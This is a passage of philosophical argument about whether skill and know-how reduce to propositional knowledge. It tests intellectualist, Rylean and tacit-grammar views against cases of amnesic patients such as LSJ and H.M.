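An amnesic patient would threaten Stanley and Krakauer's position if she practised with an unfamiliar tool, picked it up a month later with no explanation, and used it for its proper purpose, though she could not choose between films of people using it rightly and wrongly. Roy and Park's patients did not do this. A patient known as LSJ, who had played the viola in orchestras, comes closer. *Profound loss of general knowledge in retrograde amnesia* reports that an infection destroyed almost all of her hippocampus and damaged other parts of her temporal lobes. She could not name the composer of any of 61 well-known classical pieces, and did no better than chance when choosing from three names, yet *New Learning of Music after Bilateral Medial Temporal Lobe Damage* reports that many of her musical abilities survived. An intellectualist can accept LSJ's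 case, because who composed a piece is not a fact about how to play it. The intellectualist could also accept the case of the patient with the tool if she followed Stalnaker and counted using information as a way of knowing it. No such patient could then refute her view, but the view would predict very little about them.

Ryle's view would be less plausible if people who could no longer learn by practice became skilled from information alone. *Gestures make memories, but what kind?* describes patients close to this case, with impaired procedural memory and intact declarative memory. They and healthy people watched someone explain a puzzle in which one moves discs between pegs. Healthy viewers who saw high, arching gestures later moved the discs in high arcs, but the patients showed no such effect. This fits Ryle's idea that people follow a performance partly by using the competence they would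 need to give one. However, the result concerns how people moved the discs, and the patients might have understood the solution as well as the healthy viewers did.

How people lose grammatical abilities would be strong evidence for or against the view that speakers have a tacit grammar. If speakers store a rule for adding "-ed", losing it should affect all regular verbs at once, much as Evans's speaker who forgets a name can no longer understand any sentence containing it. If patients instead lost the ending one verb at a time, and kept it longest on the verbs they used most, there would be little reason to think they had stored a rule.

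Löwenstein's combination of ability and understanding would be harder to defend if someone could adapt a skilled performance to new conditions but couldn't, even at the time, tell a good attempt from a bad one. H.M. isn't an example of this, because although he had to be told again each day what the task was, while drawing he could see in the mirror when his line left the star.
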